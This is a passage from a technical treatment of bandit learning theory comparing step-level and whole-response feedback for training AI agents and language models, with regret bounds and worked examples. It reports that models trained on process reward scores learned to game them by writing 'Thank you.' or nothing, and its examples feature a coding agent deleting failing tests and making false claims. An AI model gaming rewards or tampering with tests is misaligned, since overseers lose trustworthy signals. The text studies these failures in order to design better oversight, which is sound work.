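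The upper bound assumes that some mix of policies reveals the reward of every state–action pair. In the multitask bandit, this is false if a segment has more than one step, because the learner can infer only the differences between the options at a step from the totals. The learner can instead measure each option against the first option at its step. With one score per response, this reduces the number of unknowns from 80 to 71, so the gap between the bounds is nearly as wide as before.

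### Repeated choices and separate choices

In the linear model of Liu and colleagues, with p known features and the same kind of independent noise, the upper and lower bounds for summed scores are both of order p√(kT), up to logarithms, for every G. The earlier explanation, a gap between the bounds, therefore doesn't apply to this model.

The number of segments doesn't matter here because, in the hardest problem with p features, the same secret list of p − 1 signs determines the rewards at all k steps. An action is also a list of p − 1 signs, each +1 or −1, and its reward is slightly higher for each sign that matches the secret list. A learner can therefore test one guess k times in a single response.

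The effect on a total depends on whether the learner repeats the same choice. Suppose a better option improves a step by 0.1 and each step has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.

- If the learner uses the better option at all ten steps, the total improves by 1 and has noise of 0.32. The improvement is about 3.2 times the noise. Averaging ten separate scores gives the same ratio, so nothing is lost by summing.
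- If the learner uses the better option at only one step and the other nine steps pose different problems, the total improves by 0.1 and still has noise of 0.32. The improvement is now only 0.32 times the noise, while a score for that one step gives a ratio of 1.

In the multitask bandit, every step is a different problem. The multitask bandit has p = d features, but it is easier than the hardest problem with that many features, so the bound p√(kT) is correct but loose.

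Real responses can repeat nearly the same choice or make several different ones. A coding agent that decides before each of 50 file changes whether to make a backup faces nearly the same choice 50 times, and it would learn almost as much from a summed score for the session as from 50 separate scores. If it investigates a bug, writes a fix and then reports to the user, it makes three different choices, and scoring them separately helps.

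This comparison assumes that the noise in each step's score is independent. If a judge's mood shifts the scores of all steps in a segment together, summing over more steps doesn't average out that shift. Judging more segments then helps even when the choices repeat, as long as the mood changes between segments.

For thumbs-up and thumbs-down verdicts, Liu and colleagues find the same exponential factor as before, and their lower bound, exp(kr/2G) × p√(GT), doesn't need the small constant c. They tested their algorithms over 20,000 responses on a problem with 30 states, six actions and 24 steps, with r = 0.1. As the number of judgments per response rose from 1 to 24, regret fell substantially with thumbs-up and thumbs-down verdicts but changed only slightly with summed scores. The exponential factor in this test was at most 3.3, so more verdicts can make a noticeable difference even when the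 sigmoid is far from flat.

### Segments of unequal length

Responses don't always divide naturally into equal parts. Liu and colleagues let the learner decide where to cut each response after seeing all of it. The overseer then gives each segment a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The learner gives less weight to judgments of long segments, because these may come from a flat part of the sigmoid.

In their regret bound, a segment of length ℓ contributes about e^(ℓr), and the dominant term is the square root of the sum of these contributions. Because e^(ℓr) grows faster and faster with length, equal segments give the smallest sum for a fixed number of segments. For example, if 100 steps are split into ten segments and r = 0.5, equal segments of ten steps contribute 10 × e^5, or about 1,480. Five segments of eight steps and five of twelve contribute about 2,290, which raises the square root by about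 a quarter. A segment of 55 steps would contribute about 880 billion by itself.

In their simulations with four and six segments per response, regret was lowest when the segments were equal in length and generally rose as the lengths became more unequal, especially when one segment was very long.

Equal segments also give lower regret in the multitask bandit with summed scores. With shared noise, a segment of ℓ steps has regret of order ℓ²√(nT). Cutting ten steps into five and five gives (25 + 25)√(nT) = 50√(nT), or 141,000 over a million responses. Cutting them into nine and one gives (81 + 1)√(nT) = 82√(nT), or 232,000.

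Neither argument shows that a learner should ignore content when deciding where to cut. The bound of Liu and colleagues assumes that every step in a segment might have the largest possible reward. But if gains and losses within a long segment nearly cancel, its total reward is near zero, where the sigmoid is steep and the verdict is informative. Liu and colleagues give no lower bound for this setting and leave open whether a better algorithm could gain from cutting responses based on their content.

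### The same number of labels

An overseer who scores ten steps per response makes ten times as many judgments as one who scores the whole response, so a comparison over a million responses favours step scores. Suppose instead that the overseer can afford a total of L labels. With G labels per response, the labels cover L/G responses. Substituting this for T and dividing regret by the number of responses gives an average excess harm of

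k^(3/2) × √(d/(GL)) with shared noise, and k × √(d/L) with independent noise.

For a million labels in the ten-step example, this gives the following figures.

| Labels per response (G) | Responses judged | Average excess harm, shared noise | Average excess harm, independent noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 0.283 | 0.089 |
| 2 | 500,000 | 0.200 | 0.089 |
| 5 | 200,000 | 0.126 | 0.089 |
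| 10 | 100,000 | 0.089 | 0.089 |

In the worst case, the advantage of step scores is now a factor of √k instead of k, which for ten steps is about 3.2 instead of 10. If the noise is independent across steps, step scores have no advantage. A total contains information about all ten steps, but its noise has ten times the variance of a single step's noise, so it gives a tenth as much information about each step as that step's own score.

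Counting only labels can undervalue step scores, because an overseer usually has to read the whole response to give even one score. Suppose reading a step takes as much effort as deciding on a score. A total for a ten-step response takes 11 units of effort, and ten step scores take 20. With 11 million units, the overseer can give a million totals or score every step of 550,000 responses. The average excess harm is between 0.089 and 0.283 with totals, depending on the noise, and 0.038 with step scores. If reading takes any effort, and short segments are no harder to judge than long ones, step scores are always the best use of a fixed amount of effort in this model.

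With thumbs-up and thumbs-down, the best segments are somewhat longer when the number of labels is fixed than when the number of responses is fixed. For a given number of responses, regret was proportional to exp(kr/2G) × √G. For a given number of labels, the average excess harm is proportional to exp(kr/2G) × G. With k = 100 and r = 0.5, this second expression is about 122 for 10 verdicts per response, 68 for 25, 82 for 50 and 128 for 100. It is lowest at 25 verdicts, which means segments of four steps, and ten-step segments do about as badly as judging every step.

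### Judging a few steps at random

A label can cover just part of a response. Suppose a company serves a million responses and can pay for one label per response. It can pick one of the ten steps at random and ask the overseer to score only that step, instead of asking for a total.

The learner can use importance weighting as before, but it must also divide the loss by the probability that the overseer judged the step. If the coding agent deletes a test at step 6 with probability 0.2, and the overseer judges step 6 with probability 0.1, the learner observes the loss from a deletion in only 2% of responses. In those responses, it estimates a loss of 1 as 1/(0.2 × 0.1) = 50. The average estimate over all responses is 0.02 × 50 = 1, which equals the true loss.

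The estimates are noisier than with ten step scores. The average square of the deletion estimate is 0.02 × 50² = 50, and multiplying by its probability of 0.2 gives 10, where full step scores gave 1. The noise term V in the bound for mirror descent can therefore be k times as large, or kdT, and the bound becomes

R ≤ k√(2dT ln n).

In the example this is about 182,000, compared with 57,700 for ten step scores and 577,000 for one total. The order k√(dT) gives 89,400 with constants set to one. So for the same number of labels, a score for one random step is better than a total by a factor of √k in the worst case, and equally good if the noise is independent. We derived this from the standard proof, and it holds even if an adversary picks the losses.

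Collecting one label per response can't do much better. A million labels give the learner as many scores per part as 100,000 fully scored responses would. By the earlier lower-bound argument for step scores, the average excess harm is then at least about 0.089 per response.

The overseer could instead pick one response in ten at random and score all its steps. Each step still has a one-in-ten chance of a score, so the bound is the same. This probably takes less work, because judging step 6 usually requires reading steps 1 to 5. To produce ten labels, an overseer reads 55 steps on average when scoring one random step in each of ten responses, but ten when scoring every step of one response.

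If the overseer scores j random steps per response, regret is of order k√(dT/j). This matches the independent-noise column of the first table, with j in place of G. Scoring two random steps per response gives a regret of 63,200, whereas scoring two segments of five steps can give 141,000 if the noise is shared. Random step scores also show how harmful each option is in absolute terms, which totals can't do.

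The overseer can judge some steps more often than others. Suppose one step can do harm of up to 1 and the other nine at most 0.1 each. Each step adds to the noise in proportion to the square of its largest harm, divided by the probability of judging it. If all ten steps have a probability of 0.1, the sum is 10 × (1 + 9 × 0.01) = 10.9. If the dangerous step has a probability of 0.53 and the others have about 0.053 each, the sum is 3.6. This reduces regret by a factor of about 1.7 with no extra labels.

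The probability of judging a step can also depend on what the agent did. An overseer might judge every file deletion and only one in 20 of the other steps. The learner needs these probabilities so it can divide each score by the probability that its step was judged. Otherwise it will treat deletions as more harmful because the overseer scores them more often. Every step needs a nonzero probability, because if the overseer looks only at steps that seem suspicious, the learner gets no scores for harmful steps that look ordinary.

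## When the harm of a response is not the sum of its steps

Every bound so far assumes that the harm of a response is the sum of the harms of its steps. This assumption can fail in three ways.

- One wrong step can ruin the whole response. A proof with a false fourth step proves nothing, and another false step later makes it no worse. Adding up the steps counts the same damage twice.
- Harmless steps can combine into a harmful whole. Suppose a coding agent deletes an old backup at step 3 and wipes a database table at step 8. Either action alone would lose no data, because the other copy would survive. Scored separately, both steps look harmless, but together they destroy the data.
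- A later step can repair an earlier one. If the agent overwrites a configuration file at step 4 and restores it at step 6, the sum still includes harm that no longer exists.

An overseer can always make the losses add up by scoring each step in context. The loss of a step is the harm of the response through that step minus its harm through the previous step. Wiping the table has a loss of 1 if the backup is gone and 0 if it isn't, and restoring the file has a negative loss. But the loss of an option now depends on the earlier steps, so the same option counts as a different part after each history. In the worst case, the learner again faces the 1.2 billion parts of the tree of prefixes. The alternative is to keep the 80 parts of the ten-step example and ask which kinds of harm a learner can still handle.

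### Success only if every step succeeds

*Combinatorial Cascading Bandits* (Kveton, Wen and colleagues, 2015) studies the case where one failed step makes the whole attempt fail. For example, a mail server sends a message along a route of links, and the message arrives only if every link works. If it doesn't arrive, the server learns which link failed first, but nothing about the links after it. Under this cascading feedback, if the first failure in a ten-step response is at step 7, the learner records six successes and one failure, and steps 8 to 10 stay unknown.

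Each part has a fixed probability of success and succeeds or fails independently of the others, so the probability that a response succeeds is the product of its parts' success probabilities. The algorithm, CombCascade, does the following in each round.

1. For each part, it takes the observed success rate and adds the same allowance for uncertainty as the optimistic method for summed losses. If the result exceeds 1, it uses 1.
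2. It picks the composite action with the highest product of these optimistic estimates.
3. It observes where the action first failed, if it did, and updates the parts up to that point.

Suppose that by round 10,000 the learner has seen one option for step 6 in 2,000 responses, with a success rate of 0.90, and another in 200 responses, with a success rate of 0.80. Adding their allowances of 0.083 and 0.263 gives estimates of 0.983 and 1.063. The algorithm caps the second estimate at 1 and tries that option, since its estimate is still higher. Without the cap, an estimate of 1.5 for a barely tried option could offset a one-third failure rate at another step, because 1.5 × 0.67 is about 1.

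The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so an ordinary route planner can find the best product as easily as the best sum.

Let f* be the probability that the best action succeeds. Kveton and colleagues prove that regret, here the number of extra failed responses, is at most

131 × √(kdT ln T / f*),

plus a term that doesn't grow with T. When the best action is better than every other by at least Δ, they also prove a bound of order (kd/(f*Δ)) log T. Apart from f*, these have the same order as their earlier bounds for semi-bandit feedback on summed losses, although the learner now sees less.

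The missing observations matter little because a learner can reject a bad action without knowing everything about it. If a response nearly always fails at step 2, the learner rarely sees steps 3 to 10 but can still reject the response. The proof shows that every bad action has an initial stretch that falls short of the best action by at least half as much as the whole action does. The learner observes that whole stretch with probability at least f*/2.

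The constants are again too large for practical use. With a million ten-step responses and f* = 0.9, the bound is about 14.5 million failures, but at most one million are possible.

A small f* makes the bound much worse. If the best response has 100 steps that each succeed 95% of the time, f* is about 0.006 and the bound grows by a factor of 13. *Improving Regret Bounds for Combinatorial Semi-Bandits with Probabilistically Triggered Arms* (Wang and Chen, 2017) removes f* from the bound by using the fact that an error in the estimate for one step has less effect on the prediction for the whole response when the learner rarely reaches that step. If the learner reaches step 10 in 40% of responses and misjudges that step's failure rate by 0.1, the error changes its prediction for the whole response by at most 0.04.

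In general, let p be the probability that the learner observes a part when it takes an action. Without this argument, the learner needs about (log T)/δ² observations to estimate the part within δ, which takes (log T)/(pδ²) responses. With it, the learner only needs to estimate the part within δ/p, which takes p(log T)/δ² responses. The leading term of the bound is 12√(kdT ln T). In the ten-step example, this is 1.26 million failures, still more than the number of responses, but at 10 million responses it is about 0.43 failures per response.

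The true regret is probably far smaller when failures are rare. Suppose the best option at each step fails 1% of the time, so that f* is about 0.9. After a million responses spread evenly over eight options, the learner can estimate each failure rate to within about √(0.01/125,000), or 0.00028. Missing a difference of that size causes about 280 extra failures at each step and 2,800 over ten steps, a tenth of √(kdT). This rough calculation is our own, and it works because an outcome that is nearly always the same has little noise. Nadav Merlis and Shie Mannor used the same fact in 2019 for smooth nonlinear rewards. Their algorithm estimates the variance of each part as well as its average, and their regret bound doesn't depend on the number of parts in an action, as *Risk-Aware Algorithms for Combinatorial Semi-Bandits* (2021) explains.

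### When adding up failures misleads

A learner that minimises the expected number of failures can choose the wrong action. Suppose one route has two links that each fail independently 40% of the time, and another has one link that fails 75% of the time and one that never fails. The expected number of failures is 0.8 on the first route and 0.75 on the second, so the learner settles on the second. But a message gets through the first route with probability 0.36 and the second with probability 0.25, so the learner's choice lowers the probability of delivery by 0.11 on every message.

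Kveton and colleagues simulated a problem like this with four links and two routes. The regret of their earlier algorithm for summed losses grew in proportion to the number of rounds, while CombCascade found the better route. In another simulation, the two links of one route always failed together, which breaks the assumption that links fail independently. CombCascade still found the best route, but its regret was higher.

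In the multitask bandit, if steps fail independently, the best choices for the sum are also the best for the product. The learner can change one step without changing the others, so switching to an option that fails less often improves both. The two can disagree only when one choice restricts another, as when choosing a route through a road network, or when failures at different steps depend on each other.

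The same theory covers systems in which one success is enough. Suppose five automatic checks examine a command in turn, and each independently catches 90% of harmful commands. A harmful command runs only if all five miss it, and the feedback stops at the first check that raises an alarm. In the bound of Kveton and colleagues, f* is then the probability that every check in the best set misses, which is 0.1^5, or 0.00001, and the factor √(1/f*) is about 316. Better checks make f* smaller and the bound worse, so Wang and Chen's improvement matters most for systems like this.

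### Labels that stop at the first error

Annotators have given almost exactly this kind of feedback on mathematical solutions. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) describes PRM800K, an OpenAI dataset of about 800,000 labels for the steps of 75,000 solutions written by a language model. Annotators marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, where a neutral step is correct and reasonable but doesn't make progress.

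For about 95% of the labels, the task ended at the first negative step. In an initial phase, annotators had continued past bad steps by choosing an alternative step or writing their own. Many of these solutions became long strings of reasonable remarks that made little progress, or needed constant correction.

Lightman and colleagues stopped labeling at the first error for two reasons. First, this keeps the work comparable to judging the whole solution, since deciding whether a solution is correct without checking its answer means looking for a first mistake. Second, it simplifies the comparison with whole-solution labels. Both kinds of label carry the same information about a correct solution, and for a wrong one the step labels also show where the first error is. They note that labeling later steps would give step feedback an even larger advantage.

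The steps after the first error in a proof matter little, because the proof has already failed. But a rule that ignores those steps loses information, and some of it matters for judging harm.

The learner gets far fewer labels for late steps because annotators stop at the first error. If each step of a ten-step solution has a 10% chance of an error, an annotator reaches the last step in 39% of solutions and labels 6.5 steps on average. If the chance is 30%, those figures fall to 4% and 3.2 steps. In PRM800K, annotators mostly saw solutions that a model had rated highly but whose final answer was wrong. Only 13% of the solutions in the main phase ended in a correct answer, so most of them probably have unlabeled steps at the end.

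The labels for late steps also come from an unrepresentative sample of problems. An annotator judges step 10 only when the first nine steps were fine, which happens more often on problems that are easy for the model. A learner that uses these labels therefore estimates the quality of step 10 mostly from those problems.

The rule can't record corrections. If a model makes a mistake at step 4 and corrects it at step 6, step 4 gets a negative label and step 6 gets none. The labels therefore give a learner no evidence that catching its own mistakes is good.

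If harms do add up, stopping at the first one is a bigger problem. When the coding agent deletes a test at step 6 and makes a false claim at step 9, an overseer who stops at the deletion never scores the claim. Wang and Chen's argument no longer applies, because step 9 can do harm whether or not the overseer gets that far. A learner that sees step 10 in only 4% of responses needs about 25 times as many responses to compare the options there, and its regret at that step is about five times as high. If every option at step 2 gets a mark against it, however small, the overseer never reaches step 3 and the learner learns nothing about steps 3 to 10.

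Wang and Chen prove that this kind of extra regret is sometimes unavoidable. In their example, a learner observes the part it chose only with probability p, but the outcome counts 1/p times as much when it does. A comparable case is an agent that gets access to the production database in one session out of 100 and does 100 times the usual damage if it makes a mistake there. Every learner has regret of at least √(dT/p)/170 on some problem of this kind. With p = 0.01, this lower bound is ten times as high as when the learner always observes the outcome.

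### Conditions on the way harm combines

Sums and cascades are special cases of a more general theory. In *Combinatorial Multi-Armed Bandit and Its Extension to Probabilistically Triggered Arms*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2014) give the conditions a reward function must satisfy for an optimistic learner to succeed when it sees a score for every chosen part. Stated for harm, the conditions are as follows.

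1. The expected harm of a response depends only on which parts it uses and on their average scores.
2. Harm is monotone. If the average score of any part gets worse, the expected harm of a response can't go down.
3. Harm is smooth. If every average score changes by at most x, the expected harm changes by at most γx^ω, for some constants γ > 0 and 0 < ω ≤ 1.

Monotonicity makes optimism safe. A learner that underestimates the harm of every part also underestimates the harm of every response, so it never rules out the best response by mistake. Smoothness means that good estimates of the parts give good estimates of the whole. For feedback on every chosen part, the regret bound is

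(2γ/(2 − ω)) × (6d ln T)^(ω/2) × T^(1 − ω/2),

plus a term that doesn't grow with T. The power of T is below 1 for any positive ω, so average excess harm goes to zero. Apart from the logarithm, ten times as many responses reduce it by a factor of about 3.2 if ω = 1, but only about 1.8 if ω = 1/2.

For a plain sum of k harms, γ = k and ω = 1, so the theorem's bound is of order k√(dT log T). This is √k times worse than the best bound for sums because the theorem covers so many cases.

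The harm from leaks is smooth and monotone but not a sum over steps. If an agent prints the same password at steps 3 and 7, the second leak adds no harm. If the two steps leak it independently with probabilities 0.1 and 0.2, the probability of at least one leak is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28, which is less than the sum of 0.3. Chen and colleagues use the same mathematics for an advertiser's problem in which a user who sees an advert on several pages counts once if they click at all.

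Finding the best action can be computationally hard even for someone who knows all the averages. The theory then lets the learner use a program that gets at least a fraction α of the best reward with probability β, and it measures regret against αβ times the best reward. For some of these problems, the best-known simple program guarantees about 63% of the optimum, so a learner with no regret by this standard may still earn about 37% less than the best action.

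Some natural measures of harm don't meet the requirement that averages are enough. Suppose a response is as harmful as its worst step. At step 6, one option always does harm of 0.5, and another does harm of 0 or 1 with equal probability, so both average 0.5. If the worst of the other steps always does harm of 0.5, the response does harm of 0.5 with the first option and 0.75 on average with the second. A learner that keeps only averages can't distinguish the two options.

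Chen, Hu and colleagues (2016), in *Combinatorial Multi-Armed Bandit with General Reward Functions*, solve this by having the learner estimate the whole distribution of each part's outcomes, form an optimistic version of each distribution, and pick the action that would be best if those versions were true. Regret is of order log T when the gaps between actions are fixed, and √T, up to logarithms, otherwise. The method requires the parts to be independent, which we have already found doubtful for the steps of a response.

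An overseer might also report only the worst step and how bad it was. *Combinatorial Bandits for Maximum Value Reward Function under Max Value-Index Feedback* (2023) studies a similar problem, in which the reward is the highest value among the chosen parts and the learner sees that value and which part produced it. But that learner wants a high maximum, whereas the overseer wants the maximum harm to be low.

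### Harm that exists only in the combination

Some harm can't be learned from separate step scores. Suppose an agent either keeps or deletes a backup at step 1, then either keeps or wipes a table at step 2. Deleting the backup and wiping the table together does harm of 1, and the other three combinations do none. An overseer who scores each step by itself gives all four actions a 0, because none is harmful alone.

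If the learner doesn't know in advance which of the four combinations is harmful, it faces four possible problems, and every step score is 0 in all of them. It therefore behaves the same way in all four. The shares of responses it gives to the four combinations add up to 1, so any learner's average harm over the four problems is exactly a quarter per response. In at least one problem, it does harm of at least 250,000 over a million responses, while the best fixed choice does none. Regret therefore grows in proportion to T, and more step scores don't help.

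With a single score for the whole response, the learner can solve this problem almost immediately. It repeats one combination until it sees a harm of 1, then switches to another, and has a total regret of at most 1. Here bandit feedback is better than step feedback, because the step scores omit some of the information in the total.

This doesn't contradict the theorem about smooth and monotone harm, which assumes that the learner can calculate expected harm from the scores and the action. If the overseer recorded facts such as whether a backup exists and whether the table is gone, and the company knew that losing both means losing the data, the learner could calculate the harm. But it can't discover an unknown interaction from scores that don't reflect it.

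Whole-response scores don't scale well either. The learners for total scores in earlier sections also relied on the total being a sum over steps. If any combination of ten steps can have its own harm, the learner has to treat the 8^10 responses as separate arms again. A compromise is to assume that harm comes only from single steps and pairs of steps, and to have the overseer judge each pair. A ten-step response has 45 pairs, and each pair has 64 possible combinations, which gives 2,880 parts. With k = 45 and d = 2,880, √(kdT) is 360,000 for a million responses, compared with 28,300 for single steps. For groups of three steps, it is 2.7 million. These are our own calculations, and they leave out the computation needed to find the response with the lowest total over pairs, which is a hard problem in general.

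Repairs are also interactions between pairs of steps, but ignoring them causes a different problem. An agent that tries a fix, sees the tests fail and reverts the change has done no harm. If the overseer marks down the failed fix and scores the reversal as neutral, the learner becomes too cautious about trying fixes. It also has no reason to revert, since doing nothing gets the same score.

### Scores that depend on the rest of the response

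So far each option has had one average score, regardless of the other steps. But an overseer who reads the whole response may score step 6 differently depending on the steps around it. *PRISM* (Yang, Chen and Sanghavi, ICML 2026) analyses a learner that picks a set of k items in each round and sees a score for each, where the scores depend on the set. The paper is motivated by feedback from people with different values, who may rank the same options differently in different contexts.

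A familiar example is the multinomial logit model of choice. Each item has a weight, and the probability that a user picks it is its weight divided by the sum of 1 and the weights of all the items on display. An item with weight 2 is picked with probability 2/3 if it is alone, and 1/2 beside an item with weight 1. If the other items on display stay the same, replacing an item with one of higher weight always gives a higher probability of being picked.

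The condition of Yang and colleagues, which they call pluralistic reward inconsistency with structural monotonicity, covers this model and many others. It also allows contradictory feedback, including cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Under this condition, a simple optimistic algorithm finds the best set. In our symbols, with d items in all, its regret is of order

k²√(dT log T),

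or k³d(log T)/ε if that is smaller. They also prove a lower bound of order d(log T)/ε. They describe the bounds as nearly matching, which is true for d, T and ε, but the factor k³ between them is 1,000 for sets of ten.

With 80 items, sets of ten and a million rounds, k²√(dT log T) is about 3.3 million, over 30 times the figure for fixed scores, √(kdT log T). Regret still grows more slowly than T without the assumption that scores are fixed. No learner can succeed in the backup example when every step score is 0, so no condition of this kind could cover it. An overseer who scores in context might assign half of the lost data to each of the two steps, and then the scores would at least include the harm.

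### Taking the minimum instead of the sum

The theory suggests that a learner should combine step scores in the same way that the steps determine the outcome. Companies that train language models on step scores usually get them from a process reward model, which is trained to score each step of a response. The standard training objective adds up the rewards (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*).

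People rarely add step scores when choosing among finished solutions. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the probabilities that each step was correct, which gives the probability that the whole solution is correct if the steps are independent. They also tried taking the minimum. When they chose the best of 1,860 solutions per problem, they solved 78.2% of test problems using the product and 77.6% using the minimum. The product slightly penalises longer solutions. Twenty steps at 0.95 multiply to 0.36 and ten to 0.60, while the minimum is 0.95 for both.

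Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop Summation* that training should use the minimum too. They trained a process reward model on PRM800K and used it to train three Qwen2.5 models, two with 7 billion parameters and one with 1.5 billion, on about 8,000 mathematics problems.

In the usual method, the credit for a step is the sum of the scores from that step to the end. One response from the training run had three steps of thinking about the problem, followed by six steps of trying to solve it. The thinking steps scored well, but several solution steps contained errors and had negative scores. The credits were 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82 for the thinking steps and between −0.17 and −1.24 for the solution steps. Training on this response makes thinking steps more likely and solution steps less likely, and models trained this way learned to think without trying to solve the problem.

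The alternative gives every step up to and including the worst one a credit equal to the worst score, because the earlier steps led up to it. Later steps get no credit. To avoid rewriting the training code, Cheng and colleagues multiply each score by a weight that is largest for the lowest scores, then add up the results as usual. The weight of step i is proportional to e^(−rᵢ/τ), where rᵢ is its score and τ controls how sharply the weights favour the worst step. With τ = 0.1, the value used in training, we calculate that the worst of the nine steps would get about 82% of the weight.

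The example uses a milder setting, τ = 1. All nine steps then have negative credit, and the first wrong step has the most negative, −0.32. Because the response was wrong, negative is the correct sign for every step.

On the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, training with sums collapsed at training step 25, and by step 80 average accuracy on five tests had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training. With the minimum, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps. The table gives average accuracy in percent for the best saved version of each model. "Answer check" means the only reward is whether the final answer is correct, and "both" means step scores on every problem plus an answer check on a tenth of them.

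| Base model | Before training | Step scores, minimum | Answer check | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

Step scores combined by minimum did about as well as answer checks and reached the same accuracy in about 30% of the training steps. The advantage of using step scores and answer checks together is less certain than it looks in the table. For the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, nearly all of the advantage comes from AMC23, a contest with only 40 problems, where accuracy was 82.5% with both and 60% with either alone. On the other four tests, average accuracy was 46.0% with both, compared with 45.4% and 45.3% with one alone.

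The minimum only delayed the exploitation of step scores. In every run that used step scores alone, the model eventually learned to score well without solving problems. In the run on the mathematics model, this happened at training step 270, when the step scores rose sharply and the share of correct answers fell. The model had learned to write things like "Thank you." or nothing. The process reward model scores each step using only the text up to that point, so it gave a harmless opening a high score even when nothing followed. Checking the answers to a tenth of the problems was enough to prevent this.

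The exploit with sums depends on two things that our model of a response leaves out. First, the scores could be positive, so a language model could gain by adding steps that score well, whereas with losses between 0 and 1, a harmless extra step adds nothing. Second, the language model could choose the length and type of its steps, whereas a multitask bandit always takes k steps. Switching from rewards to losses would remove the incentive to pad, but an empty response also has zero loss, so a model trained only on harm could still learn to say nothing.

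The minimum suits mathematics, where one error ruins a solution. For harms that add up, it discards information, much as labels that stop at the first error do. When the agent deletes a test and then makes a false claim at step 9, its worst step is the deletion, with a harm of 0.7, so the false claim affects neither the response's score nor any step's credit. The learner therefore has a reason to stop making false claims only in responses where it does not delete tests.

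## How errors in step judgments enter the bound

The bounds so far assume that the overseer's scores are right on average. Suppose deleting a failing test does harm of 0.7. If the overseer scores it 0.5 half the time and 0.9 the other half, the average is correct, and the learner can estimate the harm accurately from enough responses. If the overseer always scores it 0.5, the estimate stays 0.2 too low no matter how many responses the learner sees.

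### Errors that cancel

Random errors slow learning. In the proof for mirror descent, they enter the regret bound through the noise term V, which contains the average square of each score. As long as scores stay between 0 and 1, no square exceeds 1, so the bound of 57,700 for a million ten-step responses doesn't change. If errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 push some scores above 1, the average square can reach 1.25 and the bound rises by 12%, to about 64,500, but regret still grows like √T.

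### Errors that don't cancel

Let β be the largest gap between the judge's average score for a part and the part's true average loss. The learner sees only the scores, so its guarantee covers only the regret computed from them, called measured regret. True regret can be larger for two reasons.

1. The judge may underrate the harm of the learner's choices. Each response has k steps, so its true harm can exceed its score by up to kβ.
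2. The judge may overrate the harm of the best fixed response, whose true harm can then be up to kβ below its score.

Over T responses this gives

true regret ≤ measured regret + 2kβT.

The second term grows in proportion to T, like the term ρε′T in the bound of Buhl and colleagues, so with k = 10 and β = 0.01, average excess harm can stay at 0.2 per response however large T gets.

Suppose option A at step 6 causes harm of 0.100 and option B causes 0.118. If a judge scores A 0.01 too high and B 0.01 too low, the scores are 0.110 and 0.108. The learner then settles on B, which causes 0.018 more harm than A in every response.

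No algorithm can avoid this kind of loss. Suppose the judge scores all eight options at a step 0.5, when one does harm of 0.49 and the other seven do 0.51. The scores contain no information about which option is better. Averaged over the eight possibilities for the better option, a learner chooses it at that step in an eighth of responses and loses 0.02 in the rest. Over ten steps and a million responses, the total loss is 175,000, or seven eighths of 2kβT.

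The term is smaller if the errors are temporary. Xu and Li (2021), in *Simple Combinatorial Algorithms for Combinatorial Bandits*, analyse semi-bandit feedback with fixed loss distributions that an adversary sometimes corrupts. In our symbols, their regret bound is of order C + k²d/Δ, up to logarithms, where C is the total corruption. If a faulty prompt corrupts a judge's scores for 1,000 responses, C stops growing once the prompt is fixed. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019) gives a lower bound of order C for ordinary bandits, so a term of this kind is unavoidable.

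Permanent errors can also be harmless. If a judge is too strict by the same amount on all eight options at a step, the error cancels when the learner compares them. If the best option is better than the others by more than 2β, no error of size β can make another option look better than the best one. *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (2023) gives examples in which regret grows more slowly than T although the errors are larger than the gap between the best option and the rest.

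The linear term also covers errors in guessed scores for options the learner didn't take, as when an overseer assumes that commenting out a test is as bad as deleting it. For an ordinary bandit with such guesses, *Breaking the T^(3/4) Barrier for Regret Minimization With Bi-Dimensional CDFs* (2026) proves regret of order √(αT) + εT, up to logarithms, where α is the independence number and ε bounds the bias of the guesses. For one step with eight options in two families, guessing within families lowers α from 8 to 2, which reduces the first term from 2,830 to 1,410 over a million responses. If ε exceeds about 0.0014, the second term more than cancels that reduction.

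### Where the bounds cross

Suppose a judge gives one score to the whole response, and its average score for any response is off by at most b. There is only one score per response, so the same argument adds 2bT. With constants set to one and the worst case for totals, the two upper bounds are

- step scores: √(kdT) + 2kβT
- one total: k^(3/2)·√(dT) + 2bT.

Step scores have the smaller first term. Their second term is larger if kβ exceeds b, and it then dominates once T is large enough. The bounds are equal at

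T = kd(k − 1)² / (4(kβ − b)²).

In the ten-step example with b = 0.05, this is about 6.5 million responses if β = 0.01 and 80,000 if β = 0.05. The table gives the bounds on average excess harm per response, on the scale from 0 to 10.

| Responses | Step scores, β = 0.01 | Step scores, β = 0.05 | One total, b = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.289 | 1.089 | 0.994 |
| 1 million | 0.228 | 1.028 | 0.383 |
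| 10 million | 0.209 | 1.009 | 0.189 |
| 100 million | 0.203 | 1.003 | 0.128 |

Even with β = 0.01, bias contributes far more to the bound than noise does. At a million responses it accounts for 0.2 of the 0.228, so a better learning algorithm would hardly help. The step-score bound is smaller for every T if kβ is at most b, meaning that the judge's errors are no larger on the sum of ten steps than on the whole response. With b = 0.05, this requires β of 0.005 or less.

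These figures come from comparing upper bounds, and actual performance may differ a great deal. The crossing points also depend on the constants. With the constants from the proofs in earlier sections, they move to about 27 million and 330,000 responses. If the constants are set to one again and the noise in the totals is independent across steps, they move down to about 370,000 and 4,600.

### How often people agree about a wrong step

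Nobody has measured β directly for the steps of a language model's response. The nearest evidence comes from tests in which a judge must find the first wrong step of a solution. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 solutions that twelve open models wrote to mathematics problems, from grade-school to Olympiad level. Annotators with doctoral-level training marked the earliest error or declared the solution correct. They could consult reference solutions, because without them they hesitated when unsure of the right approach.

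Three annotators judged each solution. If they disagreed, more joined, up to five, until three agreed. Zheng and colleagues discarded the roughly 30% of solutions on which no three agreed. The table covers only the solutions they kept, so it overstates agreement.

| Source of problems | First three agreed, flawed solutions | First three agreed, correct solutions | Right answers with flawed reasoning |
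|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 66.7% | 95.9% | 3.5% |
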